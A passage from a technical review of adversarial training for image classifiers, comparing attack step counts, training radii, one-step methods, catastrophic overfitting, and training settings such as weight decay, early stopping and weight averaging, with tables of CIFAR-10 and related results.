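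That half point is not much larger than the noise. The result for K = 10 is an average over ten training runs with a spread of ±0.23, while for the other settings Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on validation images. The K = 10 row also repeats their baseline, for which they give a slightly larger α of 2/255 elsewhere in the paper. They report that using more than ten steps brought no significant improvement, and that training with fewer than seven often leads to gradient masking without special care.

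### What each step costs

With K attack steps, each training update takes about K + 1 gradient passes. Going from 4 steps to 8 raises the count from 5 to 9, which is 80% more computation, and adds about two points of robust accuracy. Going from 10 to 16 raises it from 11 to 17, which is 55% more computation, and adds half a point.

Measured times grow more slowly than this count suggests. In *TAET* (2025), a study of adversarial training on data with very unequal class sizes, an epoch took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, or roughly 23 seconds plus 6.2 seconds per step. Doubling from 5 to 10 steps made an epoch 57% longer, rather than the 83% expected from the count, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17%. That gain is far larger than the one Gowal and colleagues found between 4 and 8 steps. The unbalanced data may be one reason for the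 difference, so the best K for CIFAR-10 may not be the best for other datasets.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed adversarial and ordinary training in *Ignition Phase*. With K = 20, an adversarial epoch took 123.85 seconds and an ordinary one 19.25. The adversarial epoch therefore took 6.4 times as long, although it would have taken 21 times as long if time were proportional to the number of passes. Fixed overhead, such as loading data, probably accounts for much of the gap. Attack steps also take less computation than weight updates because they do not need the gradients for the weights.

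The same team trained on clean images, without the attack, for the first 20 of 100 epochs, which cut total time by 17%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97% and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%. However, this baseline is weak. Well-tuned PGD-AT reaches more than 48% even with a smaller network, and skipping the early attacks might reduce accuracy there.

### Training at a larger radius

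The training attack can use a different radius from the test attack. Training with a larger radius prepares the network for larger changes than the test attack makes, which should help on new images, where its robustness is less reliable. Gowal and colleagues trained at 1.1 and 1.2 times the usual radius and tested at 8/255 throughout. For comparison, they did the same with TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a KL term to keep predictions on altered copies close to those on the originals.

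| Method | Training radius (1/255) | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| PGD-AT | 8.8 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 58.72 |
| PGD-AT | 9.6 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 8 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | 8.8 | 82.93 | 52.80 | 59.21 |
| TRADES | 9.6 | 81.85 | 52.50 | 58.64 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, training with a 20% larger radius gave PGD-AT one more point of robust accuracy, twice the gain from raising K from 10 to 16, with no extra computation. It also reduced the lead of TRADES trained at the standard radius from 1.11 points to 0.10. A researcher who compares a new loss with PGD-AT trained at the test radius can therefore attribute to the loss a gain that a small change to the baseline would also have produced. A fair comparison should tune the radius for both methods, though, and TRADES at 8.8/255 is again a point ahead of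 the best PGD-AT result. With the extra images, the larger radius gave PGD-AT only 0.36 points and made TRADES worse.

Much larger radii make training fail. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained on CIFAR-10 with radii from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and again tested at 8/255. As the training radius grew, the robust accuracy of PGD-AT rose slightly, then dropped sharply past about 0.06, roughly twice the test radius. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they tested at 4/255 and the drop came at about 0.03, again roughly twice the test radius.

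### Stopping the attack early

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to attacks that push images too far. Ordinary PGD takes all K steps even if the network already misclassifies the image after the second. The remaining steps push the image far into another class's region, so altered images of different classes become mixed together, and training a network to fit them all makes it less accurate on clean images. They plotted the internal features of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The classes were clearly separate for clean images, heavily mixed after a full 20-step attack, and much less mixed when each attack stopped at the first misclassification.

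Their method, friendly adversarial training, changes the inner problem. Instead of the highest loss in the ball, it looks for the lowest loss among the points that the network misclassifies with some confidence:

minimise L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in the ball, subject to L(θ, x′, y) − min_c L(θ, x′, c) ≥ ρ

Here c runs over all classes and ρ is the required margin. The condition requires some wrong class to fit the network's prediction better than the true class y by at least ρ. For images with no point that meets this condition, the attack maximises the loss as usual.

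In practice, the algorithm checks the network's prediction before every step. Once the prediction is wrong, it takes τ more steps and stops. With τ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the prediction is wrong, and τ = K gives ordinary PGD. The product τα replaces the margin ρ. In the linear example used earlier for PGD, the classifier first made an error after the third step, so the attack would stop there with τ = 0 and after the fourth step with τ = 1.

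Stopping the attack early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when a few steps are enough to fool the network. As the network becomes more robust, attacks need more steps to succeed, so training automatically gets harder, with no need for a preset schedule.

Zhang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with τ up to about 2 and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. With a wide residual network, their method reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% in the 2017 results they quoted for PGD-AT. Training at a radius of 16/255 gave 87.00% and 49.86%. They concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

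These figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Ordinary training of a similar network had reached 95.2% on clean images, so a gap of about six points remained. The PGD-AT results came from an older publication rather than a new run under the same conditions, and the tests did not include AutoAttack.

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks with either full or early-stopped attacks, keeping all other settings equal. In the early-stopped runs, they raised τ by one at two points during training.

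| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Stopped early, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Stopped early, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Stopped early, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

Clean accuracy rose by three to four points. Robustness fell by less than one point under PGD, which fits what Zhang and colleagues had seen, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Early stopping therefore trades robustness for clean accuracy. This can be worthwhile, but testing with PGD alone misses most of the loss in robustness.

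Gradually strengthening the attack during training gives mixed results. Pang and colleagues increased ε from zero to its full value over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a curriculum that strengthens the attack whenever validation accuracy stops improving. It raised clean accuracy from 71.03% to 73.02% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.70% to 34.61%, the same kind of tradeoff as with early stopping.

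Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, suggest that the effect of weakening the attack depends on which images it is weakened for. They identified images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with only a tenth of the usual radius can cause it to misclassify. Reducing the perturbation of these images to that tenth, or to zero, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. This may explain why friendly adversarial training lowers robustness, since it shortens the attack on every image that the network gets wrong before the last step, including many for which the full perturbation is useful.

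### Settings in recent work

The usual CIFAR-10 setting has barely changed since 2017. Pang and colleagues trained with ten steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, and Wang, Ye and colleagues used the same setting in 2026 for CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Wang, Ye and colleagues also kept the step size at α = ε/4 when they limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to 128/255, taking steps of 32/255.

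Some researchers train with 20 steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues used steps of 2/255, for a total length of five times the radius. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, chose the same proportions, with steps of ε/4, for training on small greyscale images of clothing at ε = 0.1 and 0.2. In step-by-step records of attacks on the trained networks, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. The network had only two convolutional layers, and larger ones might behave differently. But this result and the small gain that Gowal and colleagues found beyond ten steps suggest that 20 steps are more than most training runs need.

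There is less evidence on α alone. Gowal and colleagues did not vary it at fixed K, and Rajhans and Khawarev varied it only in a test attack. *SORA* (2026) adapts the step size during fast adversarial training, which saves time by using very few attack steps. Without this adaptation, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45.56% to 17.23% on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, while clean accuracy rose from 84.69% to 89.93%. Fast training is prone to sudden collapse, especially on this dataset, so the step size probably matters far more here than in ten-step training.

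### Training attacks and test attacks

A label such as "PGD-10" gives the number of steps but not α, ε or the number of restarts, and researchers use it for both training and test attacks. A training attack has to be fast because it runs on every batch, whereas a test attack should be as strong as the researcher's compute allows.

Gowal and colleagues used ten attack steps in training and 40 when choosing the best version of each network on validation images. Their final test could take 3,000 steps per image across three attacks, each with several restarts. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 in both training and testing, but allowed five restarts in testing and none in training.

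Adding steps to a test attack usually changes the result less than adding different attacks. The ResNet-18 that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained with PGD-AT had a robust accuracy of 51.81% after 10 PGD steps, 50.34% after 100, and 46.74% under AutoAttack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a smaller gap on ImageNet, where PGD with a fixed step size typically came within 1% of the result from RobustBench's set of attacks and often matched or beat Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is a variant that starts with steps of 2ε and can halve them during the attack (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026).

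Differences in ε are easy to overlook when attacks are named only by their number of steps. In "Ignition Phase", the PGD-AT network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.88% under "PGD-20", which used ε = 8/255, and 32.23% under "PGD-100", which used ε = 10/255. The larger radius, rather than the 80 extra steps, probably accounts for most of the drop.

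## Training with a single attack step

With K = 1, each training update takes two gradient passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eight for K = 7. Adversarial training then takes only about twice as long as ordinary training, but the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 0% accuracy under PGD. Later one-step methods do much better, although some still collapse during training.

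### "Free" adversarial training

PGD-AT computes the gradient for the input and the gradient for the weights in separate backward passes, although one pass can produce both. In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues built a method on this, which they called "free" adversarial training:

1. Draw a batch, and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch (zero at the start of training).
2. Compute the loss on x + δ and, in one backward pass, its gradients with respect to δ and to the weights.
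3. Move δ by ε along the sign of its gradient and clip it to the ball.
4. Update the weights with the gradient from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch, m times in all, then go on to the next batch.

Training for 1/m of the usual number of epochs keeps the total computation equal to that of ordinary training. The weight update uses a gradient computed before the perturbation δ is updated, so the network always trains on the δ from the preceding step.

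Each new batch starts with a perturbation made for other images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, saw little reason for this perturbation to be a good starting point. They suspected it helped simply because it was not zero, and that a random start would work as well.

### FGSM with a random start

Their method is PGD-AT with K = 1 and a large step:

1. Draw each value of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
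2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ, and clip δ to the ball.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. To save time, they used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once during training. They tested the network against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

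| Training attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, zero start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, start from the previous batch's δ | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
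| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' table, PGD training with the same fast schedule was 4.6 points more robust than training with one step and a random start. The table therefore does not support their conclusion that the single step is as effective as PGD. They based that conclusion on the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack.

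Training with PGD took 5.7 times as long in total as the best one-step run. An epoch took 105 seconds with PGD and 25 with one step, which is close to the factor of four expected from the pass counts. The totals imply that the PGD run also lasted about a third more epochs.

The two methods were closer on MNIST, where robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 88.77% with one step and 89.90% with PGD. For small networks at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues used formal verification, which proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. It certified 96.8% of test images for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD, so gradient masking cannot explain the result. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, one-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, and "free" training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

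### Catastrophic overfitting

The two results of 0% come from a sudden collapse during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In one such collapse on CIFAR-10, described by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

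FGSM finds the worst point in the ball if the gradient is the same throughout. Before the collapse this was nearly true, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. But one-step training lowers the loss at only one point per image. Training can do this by curving the loss surface, which leaves the loss high elsewhere in the ball.

Suppose the loss at distance t from the clean image, in the direction of the FGSM step, is

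L(t) = L₀ + s·t·(1 − t/ε)

The loss has slope s at the clean image, peaks at t = ε/2, where it is sε/4 above L₀, and is back at L₀ by t = ε. FGSM extrapolates the slope at the clean image, which gives a predicted rise of sε for a step of ε. Training with FGSM uses only the loss at t = ε, so it does little to remove the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and turns back when the slope changes sign, so it ends up near the peak.

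Collapsed networks behaved like this in the experiments for *SORA*, where a network trained with plain FGSM classified 91.33% of images correctly after an FGSM step of 5/255 but only 38.17% after a step of 3/255. Its accuracy fell to 0.19% under PGD limited to 3/255. A test attack with too few steps can miss the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) measured 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 on a network that ten steps defeated.

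Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around that image. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

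Some images lose their robustness earlier than others. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse mainly to images for which the network gives the correct class a low probability, and they adjust the size of each perturbation to that probability. Consistent with this, Pan found that the images with the smallest lead for the correct class failed first, and that 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network no longer makes much use of features that several classes share.

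Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness. With a zero start, Wong and colleagues got 38.86% robust accuracy this way, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended early. ATDA, a method covered later that aligns clean and adversarial examples, also risks collapse because it trains on a one-step attack.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it trains the network on points throughout the ball, whereas FGSM from the clean image produces only corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every final perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so the network does not need to be trained on points inside the ball.

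They argue that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. FGSM from the clean image moves every value by ε. With a random start, a step of size α takes only a fraction α/2ε of the values to the edge, and the rest stop short of it. The root-mean-square change per value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/6ε)

For ε = 8/255, the perturbation's length is 7.1/255 at α = 10/255 and the full 8/255 at α = 16/255, the step size at which training collapsed. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of this length, so the shorter perturbation reduces the error by about a fifth.

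A shorter FGSM step worked without a random start, as expected if the perturbation's length is what matters. Starting from the clean image with α = 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full step of 8/255. All three runs used early stopping.

A random start has limited benefit. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255. "Free" training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger radii. On ImageNet, even plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

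N-FGSM, a 2022 method, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the perturbation ball and does not clip the result. Its perturbations are therefore longer than those from the original random start, yet training is usually more stable, so perturbation length cannot fully explain stability.

### The gradient-alignment penalty

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

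λ · E[1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

Here η is a random point in the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A low penalty means the gradient points the same way across the ball, so a single step finds nearly the worst point. The cosine does not depend on the length of the gradients, so the network cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking them.

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. However, training takes about three times as long as with FGSM, because each weight update requires differentiating an expression that already contains gradients. GradAlign therefore loses most of the time saved by not using PGD. In the tests for *SORA*, it failed on the tissue images of PathMNIST, with an accuracy of 0.77% under AutoAttack.

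### Choosing the step size from the curvature

*SORA* (2026) leaves the loss surface alone and adapts the step to it. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the starting point, p for its sign, and H for the matrix of second derivatives. A step of size α changes the loss to approximately

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. If the last term is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H would take far too long, but the change in the gradient after the step gives the same information. If g′ is the gradient at the perturbed image, then

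α* = α / (1 − v), with v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

The ratio v compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. In the bent-loss example, the slope changes from s to −s over a step of ε, so v = −1 and α* = ε/2, which is where the loss peaks.

The weight update already involves a backward pass at the perturbed image, so obtaining g′ takes almost no extra computation. SORA keeps a moving average of v over past batches and uses it to set the step for the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, limits α* to 2ε, and draws each value's step at random between 0 and α*.

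At ε = 8/255, the limit applies whenever v is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, v was nearly always above this value, so the adaptation hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, the step size kept changing, and removing the adaptation lowered robust accuracy by the 28 points mentioned earlier. Turning off only the random choice of steps lowered it by 0.2 points.

The cosine similarity between the two gradients also gives an early warning, as it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time, but computing it takes extra passes.

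### Drift in the weights

To study the collapse, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of past weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD.

Pan then moved the weights in small steps along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Robust accuracy fell by about three quarters, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The loss therefore provides almost no gradient to move the weights back.

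Pan addresses this by resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. This works only if the average is still robust, and with plain FGSM the average eventually loses its robustness too. Pan therefore adds two loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together. With these terms, two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed, compared with none of four runs with resets.

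Four successes are weak evidence, as Pan acknowledges, because they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The timing of the reset also matters a great deal. One run finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack when the threshold was 8 points but only 7.94% when it was 10, because the later reset used an average that had already drifted.

### One step against many under AutoAttack

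On the usual benchmarks, the best one-step methods now nearly match PGD-AT in less than half the training time. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about 20 methods trained with the same networks, data and schedule. Among the strongest were NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, and LIET, which removes label information from the attack's starting point. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in percent, and the training time on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from a later paper by Pan that uses the same protocol.

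| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| PGD-AT, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |

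Pan and Yao state that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. Several beat plain PGD-AT by more than five points, but they also use averaged weights. When PGD-AT uses averaged weights too, the one-step method LIET is half a point behind it on CIFAR-10 and level with it on Tiny-ImageNet. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar result for another one-step method, which reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with a noisy start and an added consistency term.

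Pan's method is the only one in the table that beats averaged PGD-AT on both harder datasets, by 0.25 and 0.70 points. The gain comes from the added loss terms, which PGD-AT lacked and whose weights Pan tuned for each dataset. The resets played no part because they never occurred on those datasets.

The one-step results look weaker in two other comparisons. LIET's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 50.47%, seven points below that of averaged PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, LIET leads by 55.97% to 54.17% under 50-step PGD, but this lead disappears under AutoAttack.

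The benchmark can also hide a collapse, because it keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images. *SORA* reports much larger differences between methods. These are its AutoAttack results for an 18-layer residual network, without averaged weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.48 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 21.75 | 1.90 |
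| NuAT | 45.90 | 22.13 | 10.43 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 21.56 | 35.54 |
| PGD-AT, 2 steps | 42.30 | 20.72 | 40.84 |
| PGD-AT, 10 steps | 46.15 | 22.88 | 50.70 |

NuAT is within a point of ten-step PGD-AT on both CIFAR datasets but 40 points behind it on PathMNIST. SORA is the best one-step method on PathMNIST. Its clean accuracy of 84.88% is seven points higher than that of ten-step PGD-AT, but it is 15 points less robust. Even two-step PGD-AT is five points more robust than SORA, although it needs three gradient passes per update instead of two.

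## Training settings outside the attack

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network and one that Pang and colleagues trained in 2020 are both WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. Both were trained using PGD-AT with an attack step size of 2/255. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network has 44.04% accuracy and the 2020 network has 52.19%. The 2020 training attack took ten steps instead of seven, which probably adds no more than a point or two, so most of the difference comes from settings outside the attack. By comparison, TRADES led PGD-AT by only 1.11 points when Gowal and colleagues trained both at the standard radius.

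Pang and colleagues looked up the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found little agreement. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. They then varied the settings of PGD-AT, mostly one at a time.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. With learning rate η, loss gradient g and weight decay λ, a plain update of a weight w is

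w ← w − η(g + λw)

The surveyed papers set λ to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. Pang and colleagues found large differences in results between these close values. WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as WRN-34-10. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
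| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On the narrower network, accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.8 points higher with the highest weight decay than with the lowest. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so tuning weight decay on clean images would miss the effect. Doubling the network's width adds only about one point.

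Networks trained with low weight decay learn faster at first but start to overfit earlier. Earlier overfitting does not fully explain why a weight decay of 0.0005 works best, because this value still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. Their plots of the decision boundary also show wider margins around the images with this weight decay.

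Shorter training runs gain less from higher weight decay. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points to PGD-AT over 110 epochs, but only 1.1 points to one-step training over 15 epochs and 1.4 points to "free" training over 24 epochs.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Longer runs rarely hurt accuracy on new images in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that they do in adversarial training. They repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 training, which cuts the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training, and it also affects TRADES.

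The same decline appeared on every dataset tested. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD in percent, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The ImageNet result is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, and its accuracy varied by about nine points over the last epochs.

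The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier version of the network. Choosing that version by its accuracy on test images would leak test information into the choice, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for validation. On an 18-layer residual network, the version chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test images.

TRADES lost its apparent advantage over PGD-AT when both used early stopping. The original TRADES result was 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, using code that stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. PGD-AT with the same architecture and early stopping reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping alone matches nearly all the gains claimed for newer methods, which is a broad conclusion to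 draw from PGD results. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 53.42% for their PGD-AT network and 53.08% for the original TRADES network, but the PGD-AT network is twice as wide.

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly gave smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted, and their best robust accuracy was lower than with sudden cuts. Pang and colleagues made the cuts at epochs 100 and 105 and stopped at 110, which leaves little time for overfitting. In their tests, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 0.4 points.

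Rice and colleagues also tested several standard ways to reduce overfitting. Cutout hides a square patch of each image, and mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout, 50.9% with mixup and 44.8% with stronger weight decay, all below the 53.1% from early stopping. Combining these methods with early stopping raised robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

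The weak result for weight decay does not contradict Pang and colleagues. The lowest value Rice and colleagues tried was 0.0005, the best of the three common values, so their test shows only that raising weight decay above that does not replace early stopping.

### Optimiser, batch size and other settings

Pang and colleagues tested the remaining settings mostly on ResNet-18. Their baseline used batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each update. Each row of the table changes one setting, except for one row that raises both the batch size and the learning rate.

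| Change | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Adam optimiser | 83.20 | 48.87 | 44.04 |
| AdamW optimiser | 81.68 | 46.58 | 42.39 |
| Batch size 512 | 83.40 | 50.69 | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 82.16 | 53.36 | – |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 82.73 | 54.22 | 49.20 |
| Softplus activation | 82.80 | 54.30 | – |

**Optimiser.** Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, and AdamW is a version that applies weight decay separately. Pang and colleagues found that Adam gave slightly better clean accuracy than SGD but was 4.5 points less robust. They tried only one initial learning rate for Adam, 0.0001, so better tuning might narrow the gap. SGD is not the standard choice for every architecture. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*,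 used the Lion optimiser for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

**Batch size.** An epoch has a quarter as many weight updates with 512 images per batch as with 128. If the learning rate stays the same, training makes less progress in the same number of epochs. On WRN-34-10, the larger batch lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, and multiplying the learning rate by four raised it to 55.49%. Clean accuracy rose slightly with the larger batch, so it did not reveal the drop in accuracy under PGD.

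**Batch normalisation.** In train mode, a batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch and updates the running averages used at test time. In eval mode, it uses the stored averages without updating them. Generating attacks in train mode therefore mixes statistics from half-finished adversarial images into the stored averages. Switching to eval mode while generating attacks raised the clean accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 86.07% to 87.38% and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.19% to 51.93%. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode, but only the clean accuracy results support it. When they also used Softplus and label smoothing, eval mode lowered the same network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points.

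**Label smoothing** of 0.1 lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Values of 0.1 to 0.4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Because label smoothing can mask gradients, Pang and colleagues also ran RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. On ResNet-18 with smoothing of 0.2, the gain was 0.3 points under RayS and 0.7 under AutoAttack. Effects this small are hard to tell from chance, since ten PGD-AT runs by Gowal and colleagues had a spread of ±0.23.

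**Activation function.** ReLU has a kink at zero, while Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth curve of similar shape. Replacing ReLU with Softplus added 0.7 points under PGD on ResNet-18 and 0.5 under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10. Pang and colleagues conclude that smooth activations help small networks most, but GELU, which is also smooth, was 1.4 points worse than ReLU on ResNet-18. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports a stronger effect for SiLU, a smooth function equal to x times the logistic function of x. A ResNet-18 with SiLU did not overfit, and its robust test loss stayed below that of the best early-stopped ReLU network.

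Combining these settings improves robustness by less than the sum of their separate gains. The best combination gave WRN-34-10 53.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.8 points more than the right weight decay alone.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network that does not take part in training. After each update of the weights θ, the copy changes to

θ_avg ← τ·θ_avg + (1 − τ)·θ

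With τ = 0.995, the copy is mostly an average over the last few hundred updates. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of single updates and takes almost no time.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging added 6.2 points to the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The gain seems to be smaller when the network is trained on more data. RobustBench lists two versions of a wide residual network trained with additional images. The version with averaged weights has 62.54% robust accuracy, and the version without has 61.56%.

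### Additional images

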